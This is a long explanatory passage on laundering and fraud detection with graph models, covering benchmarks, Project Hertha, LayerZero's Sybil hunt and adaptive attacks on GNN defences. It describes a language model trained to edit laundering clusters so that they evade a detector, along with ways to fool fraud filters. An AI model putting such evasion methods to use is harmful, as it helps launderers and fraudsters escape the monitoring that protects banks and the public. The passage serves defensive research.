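The laundering in AMLworld follows a fixed set of patterns, so a detector can score well by memorising them. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to prevent this. It covers a simulated year with 47,526 accounts and 3.03 million transfers, of which 4,641 are laundering. Each account holder has a profile that influences how often and how much they pay, so a transfer can be ordinary for a wholesaler but suspicious for a student.

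Chen and colleagues had a language model edit known laundering clusters, with a limit on how much it could change. The model learned to make edits that lowered the score from a detector they had already trained, while keeping the transfers valid. The researchers then placed the edited clusters among simulated customers whose usual activity was consistent with the clusters.

They trained detectors on the earlier part of each benchmark and tested them on the latest part. The table shows the results for Multi-PNA when it used only information about transfers.

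| Benchmark | AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SAML-D | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| AMLSim | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| AMLworld | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| TransXion | 0.97 | 0.35 |

On TransXion, the detector's AUC was about as high as on the other benchmarks, but its PR-AUC was much lower. Although it still separated most laundering from most ordinary payments, there were many more false alarms at the top of its ranking, which investigators would check first. The SAML-D benchmark was almost trivial. Its largest connected group held less than 0.1 per cent of accounts on an average day, compared with 89 per cent on TransXion, so a laundering scheme that linked several accounts probably stood out.

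Chen and colleagues built TransXion to lower a detector's score, so a low score on it does not prove that it is realistic. To separate the editing from the rest of the simulation, they also applied it to AMLworld and left the other payments unchanged. Multi-GIN's PR-AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.51. When the language model edited the clusters without learning from the monitor, Multi-GIN's score fell to 0.54, but XGBoost's rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.40. When the monitor was a set of decision trees instead, Multi-GIN's score fell to 0.43. An attacker may therefore not need to know which kind of detector a bank uses.

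The detectors did somewhat better when Chen and colleagues gave them the customers' profiles. Multi-PNA's score rose from 0.35 to 0.37 and Multi-GIN's from 0.29 to 0.32. Profiles helped XGBoost on TransXion but slightly hurt it on AMLworld, where the profiles contain less useful information.

### What each bank can see

The detectors in these experiments used data from the whole payment network, which no real bank can see. AMLworld's Small HI dataset spreads its accounts over 20,053 institutions, an average of about 26 each. If a laundering cycle passed through five of them, each would see only one payment in and one payment out. A payment system's operator can see more of the chain but knows less about the people involved.

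Project Hertha, run by the Bank of England and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation owned by central banks), tested how much the operator's view would help. The Hub's 2025 report, *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, describes a simulated year of British payments with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions. Experts designed 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, which involved 1 per cent of the accounts.

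In the test, each bank saw everything about its own customers, including cash and card payments. The operator saw the time, amount and purpose of each payment in its system, with codes in place of names. Each party flagged the 1 per cent of accounts it considered riskiest. The table shows the share of illicit accounts they found. Schemes are "known" if their type was in the detectors' training data and "new" otherwise.

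| Schemes | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks using the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The operator did worse than the banks, but its scores helped them to find 12 per cent more illicit accounts, raising the share found by five percentage points. The improvement was largest for new types of scheme and for schemes spread across many accounts at several banks. It was smaller for schemes that used few accounts or mixed payment methods, such as cash and bank transfers, because the operator could not see all the steps. Banks did best when they used the operator's score as one input to their own models and learned from past investigations when to rely on it. Simply combining the two scores helped less.

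Project Aurora, an earlier BIS experiment, had suggested that sharing data could improve detection threefold and cut false alarms by 80 per cent. Its baseline was banks that worked alone and used fixed rules. Hertha's banks already used machine learning, so there was less to gain. The BIS Innovation Hub calls Hertha's improvement "material, but small" and says that payment data is only part of what detection requires.

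Hertha also did not test how launderers would react to the detectors, because its schemes were fixed before the detectors ran. The simulation left out business accounts, and the researchers did not study the legal and practical problems of sharing scores. After Aurora's first phase, the BIS Innovation Hub had concluded that only real-world trials could show whether such cooperation was feasible.

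### Scarce labels and costly alarms

Every transfer in a simulation has a correct label, but most transfers in a real bank have none, because staff have time to investigate only a small fraction. Deprez and colleagues add that criminals keep changing tactics, which makes old labels less useful. If a bank trains a detector on its past reports and treats everything else as legitimate, the detector learns to treat undiscovered laundering as normal. Adversarial training also depends on labels. In the Delft experiment, the simulated launderer redirected transfers taken from a complete list of the illicit ones, which no bank has.

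In Hertha, a method trained on labelled past cases found 39 per cent of the illicit accounts, while one that looked for unusual accounts without any labels found 6 per cent. The trained method did better even on new types of scheme, where it found 31 per cent and the other found 5 per cent. Between 92 and 95 per cent of the accounts that the method without labels flagged were legitimate, because most unusual behaviour is not criminal. The BIS Innovation Hub therefore recommends that banks tell the operator the result of each investigation, so that it can retrain its models.

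A bank can use only as many alerts as its investigators have time to check. When Hertha's operator flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5 per cent were legitimate. To find 51 per cent of the illicit accounts, it had to flag so many that 73 per cent of those flagged were legitimate. Many existing bank systems do worse, with up to 95 per cent of alerts false, according to industry research that the BIS Innovation Hub cites. An attack that lowers a detector's PR-AUC therefore does harm even if the detector still ranks most launderers above most legitimate customers, because investigators run out of time before reaching the launderers.

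A graph can also help after a system has raised an alert. Shahbazi and colleagues cite a GNN that rechecked the alerts of a rule-based system and removed a third of the false ones while keeping 98.8 per cent of the true ones. They also tested a tool that shows investigators which transfers led to an alert. The transfers it picked overlapped with the simulation's actual laundering patterns by 21 per cent on average, compared with 1 per cent for the weaker methods they tried. Even with this tool, an investigator would have to work out most of the pattern.

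### LayerZero's search for people with many wallets

Anyone can see every transfer on a public blockchain, but wallets have no names attached and one person can open as many as they like. This became a problem in 2024 for LayerZero, whose software sends messages and assets between blockchains. The company planned an airdrop, a giveaway of its new token to past users, and some people had used the service from large numbers of wallets to collect many shares.

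*Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024) set out the plan on LayerZero's website on 3 May. Almost 6 million wallets had used LayerZero, and the company wanted to reward the people most likely to keep using it. The post's examples of Sybil activity included one entity running tens, hundreds or thousands of wallets, moving one cent back and forth between blockchains, and using certain apps popular with reward hunters. A person with a single wallet could do either of the last two, so LayerZero was using "Sybil" more broadly than researchers do, to cover people's motives as well as how many wallets they had.

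LayerZero offered to let anyone who admitted to Sybil activity within 14 days keep 15 per cent of the tokens they were due. Those it caught later would get nothing. Staying silent therefore yielded more tokens on average unless the chance of being caught was above 85 per cent. LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, said that owners had reported up to 100,000 wallets by 13 May (ForkLog, 2024).

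LayerZero worked with two analysis companies, Nansen and Chaos Labs, to find the rest. They first flagged over 2 million wallets, then cut the list to 803,093 to make it more accurate, according to Coinspeaker's *LayerZero to Begin Reward Distribution for Sybil Bounty Hunters*. This reduced the list from a third of all wallets to about 13 per cent. LayerZero called the list preliminary and said wallets could be removed as the method changed, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* (2024).

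LayerZero then offered outsiders 10 per cent of the tokens of any further Sybil they exposed, and published the transaction data and rules for these bounty hunters. A report had to cover at least 20 wallets, prove that a single person or organisation controlled each cluster, and use a method unlikely to misclassify real users. This standard was stricter than the one in the May post, since moving a cent between blockchains would not prove that two wallets had the same owner. One report could include several clusters if the same method had identified them all, so the minimum of 20 did not necessarily protect someone with only five or ten wallets.

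In Flipside's *Finding LayerZero Sybil Clusters*, an analyst drew a graph linking sources of funds to the wallets they paid, then grouped the wallets that also behaved alike. This produced 263 new suspects in four clusters. The analyst checked them against patterns that LayerZero and its partners had already identified and dropped any that did not match. That check removes doubtful cases, but it cannot show whether the original patterns were right. A shared source of funds is also ambiguous evidence, like a shared device, because many unrelated customers withdraw money from the same exchange.

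The bounty opened on 18 May and soon brought in more messages than LayerZero could handle. By 20 May, Pellegrino had stopped accepting reports for "a day or two", according to ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* (2024). The rules encouraged haste, since only the first valid report of a wallet earned the reward, and anyone who filed a bad report lost only the time spent on it. The LayerZero Foundation made the final decision on which reports were valid.

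According to The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024), 1.28 million wallets qualified for tokens. About 4.7 million did not, nearly six times the number on the first Sybil list, so most of them must have failed the other conditions or been added to the list later. LayerZero had no independent record of who owned the wallets, so it could not calculate how many genuine users it had excluded.

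LayerZero's traffic gives some indirect evidence that many users had come for the tokens. The network carried 348,000 messages on the day before the company recorded which wallets had used it, and 31,000 on 17 June. The Block attributes the fall to departing Sybils, although genuine users who had hoped for a reward may also have left. Later that month, around the time of the giveaway, traffic returned to about 300,000 messages a day.

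## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts

SINCon, the defence for rumour detectors, did well against an attacker who kept choosing targets with the defence's own influence formula. In a harder test, the attacker studies the defence before deciding what to change. When researchers ran that test on some of the best-known early defences for GNNs, most of the defences lost much of their apparent protection.

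### Filtering out neighbours that look different

Early defenders noticed that the most damaging attacks mostly added edges between nodes with different features and labels, so they tried to find and remove such edges. Jaccard filtering does this before training by deleting edges between nodes whose Jaccard similarity is below a threshold. The Jaccard similarity of two nodes is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If two accounts have five features each and share two, their similarity is 2/8, or 0.25, and the filter deletes the edge between them if the threshold is above 0.25.

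Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, moved the filter inside the network, where it works on the descriptions that the GNN computes in each round. It first gives each neighbour $v$ of node $u$ a weight:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w \in N(u)} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{n_u}{n_u+1}$$

Here $s_{uv}$ is the similarity of the two descriptions, $n_u$ is the number of neighbours whose similarity is not zero, and the node's own description gets the remaining weight of $1/(n_u+1)$. If a node has three neighbours with a similarity of 0.9 and a fourth with 0.1, the three get weights of about 0.26 each and the fourth gets 0.03. A plain average over the node and its neighbours would give all five a weight of 0.2.

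GNNGuard drops an edge if a learned function of the edge's weights at both ends falls below a threshold. It also mixes each round's weights with those of the previous round, because training can become unstable if many edges are dropped at once. Zhang and Zitnik built it to defend against poisoning attacks and reported that it outperformed existing defences by 15.3 per cent on average.

### Attacks designed against the defence

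An attacker who knows about a filter can use the whole budget on edges that pass it. Until 2022 hardly anyone had tested how much this would matter. Researchers usually calculated an attack on an ordinary graph convolutional network, then ran the defended network on the altered graph.

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories. Before running any experiments, they chose seven, including Jaccard filtering and GNNGuard, usually taking the most cited defence in a category. They tuned each one to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on clean data, then designed an attack against it.

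On two graphs of scientific papers, the defences' robustness scores, which combine accuracy over a range of attack budgets, were about 40 per cent lower against adaptive attacks than against the usual ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary undefended network. The worst, which replaces the graph with a simplified approximation to smooth out odd edges, fell below 24 per cent accuracy on one graph when the attacker changed 2 per cent of the edges. Two others kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than originally reported. One trains on randomly altered copies of the data, and the other replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median.

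The most effective attacks differed between defences. Deleting edges worked unusually well against GNNGuard, probably because a filter can remove suspicious edges but cannot restore missing ones. The researchers broke Jaccard filtering in about half an hour and the simplified-graph method in three days.

### Guarantees against every attack within a limit

A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is safe, because a better attack may exist. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim tested this on a synthetic graph with a linear detector, for which they could compute the worst possible attack exactly. The detector's AUC was 0.89 without an attack, 0.61 under two of their standard attacks, 0.42 under a stronger one, and 0.17 under the worst possible attack.

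A certificate avoids this problem by proving that the score cannot fall below some value, whatever the attacker does within a stated limit. In the toy detector from the first section, an account with a suspicion of 0.8 and four neighbours at 0.9 scores 0.85, and the detector flags scores of 0.6 or higher. Suppose the attacker can only add edges. No neighbour can have a suspicion below 0, so after five additions the neighbours' mean is at least 3.6/9, or 0.4, and the score is at least 0.6. The detector will therefore flag the account whichever five edges the attacker adds.

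At six additions the lower limit falls to 0.58 and the guarantee no longer holds, but an attacker whose ordinary contacts have a suspicion of 0.1 would need seven. The certificate is pessimistic because it allows for a neighbour with zero suspicion, which may not exist.

To certify a whole ranking, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim calculate the lowest score each fraudulent node could reach, then count how often it still beats a genuine node's score. This gives a guaranteed AUC. In a GNN, the bounds get looser with each round, so the guarantee can be very weak. For decision trees that use the Yelp review graph, their strongest attack with a small budget reduced the AUC to 0.44, while the certificate guaranteed only 0.07. The true worst case lies between these values. The gap between the AUC under attack and the guaranteed AUC was wider than 0.05 for 17 of 20 combinations of a non-linear graph detector,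 a dataset and a budget.

Even a strong certificate covers only the changes it describes. These certificates assume that fraudsters edit their own edges and that genuine nodes' scores do not change. They do not cover altered features or a detector that retrains on the altered graph. FRAUDAR's proven limit on hidden fraud also depends on an assumption about what share of a customer's followers the seller supplies.

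### Training on simulated attacks

Adversarial training is less ambitious, since it trains the detector on examples of attacks without proving that it will withstand them. Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, tried it in a neighbouring field, detecting infected machines from traffic inside a company's network. In their graph, the nodes are the endpoints of connections and the edges are the connections.

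One defence trained a GNN on normal data for 100 rounds, because attacked examples can destabilise a network that has not yet learned the basic patterns. For another 100 rounds, it added copies of harmless connections and moved both ends of each copy to the endpoints with the fewest connections, because these are the easiest to disguise. The number of altered copies grew every 20 rounds.

In the tests, infected machines hid by opening harmless connections to random machines. Without an attack, the ordinary detector caught all the traffic of a botnet called Menti. Under attack, it caught an average of only 3 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the hardened detector. The gains were largest for five of the 13 threats. On clean data, the hardened detectors' average F1 score rose slightly on both datasets, but their precision fell from 0.980 to 0.974 on one and from 0.995 to 0.993 on the other.

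The altered copies used in training closely resembled the test attack, since both were made by adding harmless connections. Galli and colleagues warn that adversarial training generally works only against attacks like those in training and can give a false sense of security. Their attacker also did not adapt to the hardened detector. Nash-Detect, which trained its mixture of detectors against five fixed spamming strategies, has the same limit.

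### The trust trap

A detector can withstand some attacks and still be the wrong choice, if one that ignores the graph would have done better. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim compare each graph detector with its graph-free counterpart, the same kind of model trained on the nodes' features alone. They call the situation a trust trap when the graph detector wins on clean data but does no better, or worse, under attack:

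$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} > 0 \ge \Delta_{\text{attack}}(B, c)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the AUC of the graph detector minus that of the graph-free detector. $B$ is the budget for each fraudulent node, and $c$ lists how much of that budget it takes to add or delete a link of each type.

The prices depend on what the fraudster has to do to add or cut each link. In the first scenario for the Yelp review graph, accounts are cheap. Adding a same-author link costs 2 because the fraudster has to post from an account with a history, while cutting one costs 0.5 because the fraudster can use a fresh account for each review. Links between reviews of the same product cost 1 to add and 4 to cut, since a campaign can hardly avoid reviewing the product it is promoting. In the second scenario, the site verifies identities, and adding or cutting a same-author link costs 25. The table gives each detector's AUC on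 Yelp. "Reviews only" marks a model that doesn't use the graph.

| Detector | No attack | Cheap accounts, budget 2 | Verified accounts, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, reviews only | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| R-GCN | 0.915 | 0.043 | 0.639 |
| GNNGuard-style filter | 0.917 | 0.169 | 0.850 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.846 | 0.773 | 0.808 |
| R-GCN, adversarially trained | 0.866 | 0.679 | 0.834 |
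| Decision trees, reviews only | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| Decision trees with the graph | 0.960 | 0.442 | 0.924 |
| Same trees, adversarially trained | 0.962 | 0.919 | 0.944 |

An AUC of 0.043 means the detector ranked almost every genuine review as more suspicious than almost every fake one. A budget of 2, which allows only one new same-author link or two new product links, was enough to cause this. CARE-GNN lost much less than the GNNGuard-style filter, perhaps because it had gained so little from the graph.

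Adversarial training helped a great deal, but seldom enough for the detectors to beat models that ignore the graph. When attackers used cheap accounts, the adversarially trained R-GCN scored below the graph-free neural network on all five public datasets. On Yelp it also lost five points of AUC on clean data. The adversarially trained trees lost no AUC on clean data, and they beat their graph-free counterpart when attackers used verified accounts. Results could also vary erratically with the length of training. On a graph of Chinese companies, the R-GCN's AUC under attack was 0.49 after 50 rounds of training, 0.27 after 100 and 0.53 after 200.

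All 58 failures mentioned in the first section, out of 90 settings, were trust traps. The 90 settings combine the five public datasets with six graph detectors trained on clean graphs and three combinations of prices and budget. The researchers also generated a sixth graph and tested it separately. All 18 settings on one public dataset, a graph of crowd workers linked by shared tasks, were traps.

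The graph of Chinese companies had no traps, but only because using the graph did not help even on clean data. Its detectors still collapsed under attack, with the R-GCN falling from 0.63 to 0.003. Between 70 and 91 per cent of the fraudulent companies had no neighbours through a given type of link, so a single added link gave such a company its only neighbour of that type. The count of 58 leaves out these failures, so it understates how often the graph detectors did worse under attack.

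The comparison favours the graph-free models in one respect, because the simulated fraudster could change links but not features, so the attack could not affect a model that uses only features. In a separate test, fraudsters could also alter their features. This hurt every detector, and it hurt the graph-free ones more as long as the links stayed untouched. Links that are hard to change therefore help protect a detector against fraudsters who rewrite their profiles.

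### Which type of link to protect

A platform can make a type of link harder to manipulate, for example by verifying identities, and would like to know where this helps most. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim answer with a measure called exposure, which is the most that one unit of the fraudster's money can move a node's score. For adding links of type $r$ in a simple GNN, it is at most

$$\frac{\Lambda\,\lVert W_r\rVert\,D_r}{c_r\,(d_r+1)}$$

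where $\lVert W_r\rVert$ is the weight the detector gives to that type of link, $D_r$ is how far a new neighbour can differ from the average of the existing ones, $c_r$ is the price of a link and $d_r$ is the number the node already has. $\Lambda$ measures how strongly the final score reacts. A type of link is most exposed when the detector relies on it heavily, it is cheap, and nodes have few of it.

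Suppose a detector scores an account as 0.4 times its own suspicion, plus 0.3 times the mean suspicion of accounts on the same devices, plus 0.3 times the mean suspicion of accounts that reviewed the same products. A fraudster has three device neighbours at 0.9 and thirty product neighbours that average 0.5, and can add an ordinary neighbour at 0.1 to either group. Adding it to the device group lowers that group's mean to 0.7 and the score by 0.06, while adding it to the product group lowers the score by about 0.004.

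If a device link costs 10 and a product link costs 1, device links still give the fraudster a better return, at 0.006 per unit of cost against 0.004 for product links. Doubling the price of device links lowers their return to 0.003, so the fraudster's best attack switches to product links. Raising the price of device links further would not stop that attack.

The researchers tested the idea by making one type of link at a time prohibitively expensive and calculating how much more a fraudster would then need to spend to trap a linear detector. In 85 per cent of the 146 trials, the fraudster's spending did not need to rise, because the cheapest attack did not depend on that type of link. Choosing by exposure per unit cost, which the defender can compute without simulating any attack, identified the best type to protect in 15 of 16 cases. Choosing the cheapest type was right in 7 cases, and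 choosing the most informative type was right in 5.

Of these cases, only Yelp used real data, and the rest used synthetic graphs. For decision trees, the same pick was best on only two of five graphs. The ranking is therefore a reasonable first guess for a simple detector, but a team with a more complex one would still have to simulate attacks.

### Using a link type only where there are enough links

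Raising the prices attackers pay is slow, but a defender can also change how the detector uses existing links. A degree gate lets a type of link affect a node's score only if the node has at least a set number of those links.

This version of the toy detector uses only an account's own suspicion if the account has no neighbours. Account A has a suspicion of 0.8 and no device neighbours. Account B has a suspicion of 0.5 and ten device neighbours at 0.9. The fraudster can add up to two ordinary neighbours at 0.1 to each account.

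| Detector | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the graph | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uses all device links | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Uses device links if there are at least three | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the graph-free detector always misses B, and the ordinary graph detector misses A after the attack. Only the gated detector catches both. The fraudster would have to add three links to A to open its gate, or remove eight from B to close its gate. If the fraudster could add three links per account, A's gate would open, A would score 0.45, below the threshold, and the gate would no longer help.

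Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim prove that, in a simplified model, this advantage over both dropping a link type and giving it less weight is strict. The result requires that some nodes have no links of that type, the links carry information, and the fraudster's attack budget is too small either to open the gate or to close it.

Those conditions seldom occur together. Gating helped on only two of the 17 types of link tested across real, simulated and synthetic graphs. It raised AUC by at most 0.021 on same-author links on Yelp, which 82 per cent of fake reviews lack, and by up to 0.061 on links between simulated payments made with the same card. The 170 comparisons covered several budgets and prices for each type of link. The gated detector won 14, tied 134 and lost 22, and it never won when the fraudster had a large enough budget to open the gate.

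### Prices that nobody has measured

All these results depend on prices that Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim assumed. Only the ratio of price to budget matters in their model, so a platform would need to know roughly how many links of each type a fraudster can afford, but not the prices in dollars.

Misjudging link prices can make a detector perform worse than one that ignores the graph. In one test, the defender chose which links to use from price estimates that were typically wrong by a factor of two or three. The resulting linear detector did worse than its graph-free counterpart in 11 of 40 trials, by as much as 0.67 in AUC. The losses came from cheap links whose prices were overestimated.

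Planning for the lowest plausible prices was much safer. With a wide enough range around the estimate, the detector never did worse than the graph-free one, but its average gain was zero. Even a defender who knew the true prices gained only 0.003 on average. A platform that has no idea what its fraudsters' costs are therefore loses little by ignoring the graph, at least on datasets like these, where the features already provide much of the information.

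### What a security team can do

In the Yelp scenario with verified accounts, a detector can lose the benefit of links that are hard for an attacker to add if it also uses links that are easy to add. A linear detector that uses all three link types does no better than its graph-free counterpart at a budget of 1, because the fraudster attacks through the product links. A detector that uses only same-author links keeps its advantage until the budget reaches 25. A team that has paid for identity verification should therefore consider removing the easily added links from its detector, since verification doesn't protect them.

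A team that can raise the price of a type of link can estimate how much it needs to rise. At the cheap-account prices, same-author links on Yelp withstand a fraudster only up to a budget of 2, and their price would have to rise about tenfold for them to withstand a budget of 20.

The second safeguard is to keep a graph-free detector trained and ready. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim's selection method, CARS-D, compares up to three detectors: the graph-free model, one that uses a chosen subset of link types, and one with gates. It attacks each on labelled data held back from training and keeps the one that performs best. It chose the graph-free model in 82 per cent of 225 selections. Where identities were expensive to fake, it kept some links and gained up to 0.07 in AUC. The certificates were also far tighter for the detectors it chose, because they either ignored the graph or relied mostly on links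 that the fraudster could not afford to change.

The method needs labelled fraud cases to test on. With only 5 per cent of the usual validation labels, it picked something worse than the graph-free model in 9 per cent of trials. A bank that has confirmed few cases of laundering would face that problem.

Testing is the hardest part to get right. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest starting with quick checks, such as running the detector on graphs altered to fool other defences, and they published a collection of such graphs. If any of them fools the detector, the team can stop testing. If none does, the detector may still be vulnerable. The simplified-graph method would have passed part of this check, yet it failed under an attack designed for it. The next step is to attack the detector directly. If a filter prevents the tester from calculating which edges matter, the tester can switch it off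 while searching for changes to the graph and switch it back on to measure the damage.

### How much freedom real attackers have

Many published attacks give the attacker more freedom than any fraudster has, so a defence that fails against them may still be worth using. The attacks on the seven early defences assumed perfect knowledge of the detector and could add or delete any edges in a graph of scientific papers, up to a set number. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries are unlikely to know everything, so attacks calculated on a stand-in for the detector still matter for security. In 15 of 16 comparisons, an attack designed for one defence did more damage to it than attacks designed for other defences. Hiding a detector's details therefore probably gives some protection.

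However, attackers with limited freedom did great damage in these tests. Galli and colleagues simulated intruders who could not see the detector's verdicts, training data or design, and could only open connections from machines they had infected or add new ones. These intruders still hid almost all of the Menti traffic from the ordinary detector. On Yelp, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim's graph detectors failed even when the fraudster could change only the facts about a review, such as its author, and not the links directly.

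Secrecy gave little protection in another of their tests, in which a simulated gang on Yelp chose which of its reviews to use its budget on. The AUC of the decision trees fell to 0.42 when the gang used the real detector's scores, and to 0.44 when it used the scores of a stand-in trained on different labels. The gang used the stand-in only for this choice, so the test does not show how well a gang that knew nothing else would have done.

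This suggests tightly limiting what the simulated attacker can change while assuming it knows a lot about the detector. What a fraudster can change depends on how the platform works, and a team can list it fairly reliably. Knowledge is harder to limit because fraudsters learn from every ban, as Facebook found. The Delft laundering experiment also supports limiting the changes, since training against a launderer who could move only criminal transfers reduced accuracy less than training against one who could redirect anyone's. A review site could therefore leave out attacks that delete the link between two genuine customers' reviews, but should assume that the fraudster knows the filter's threshold.
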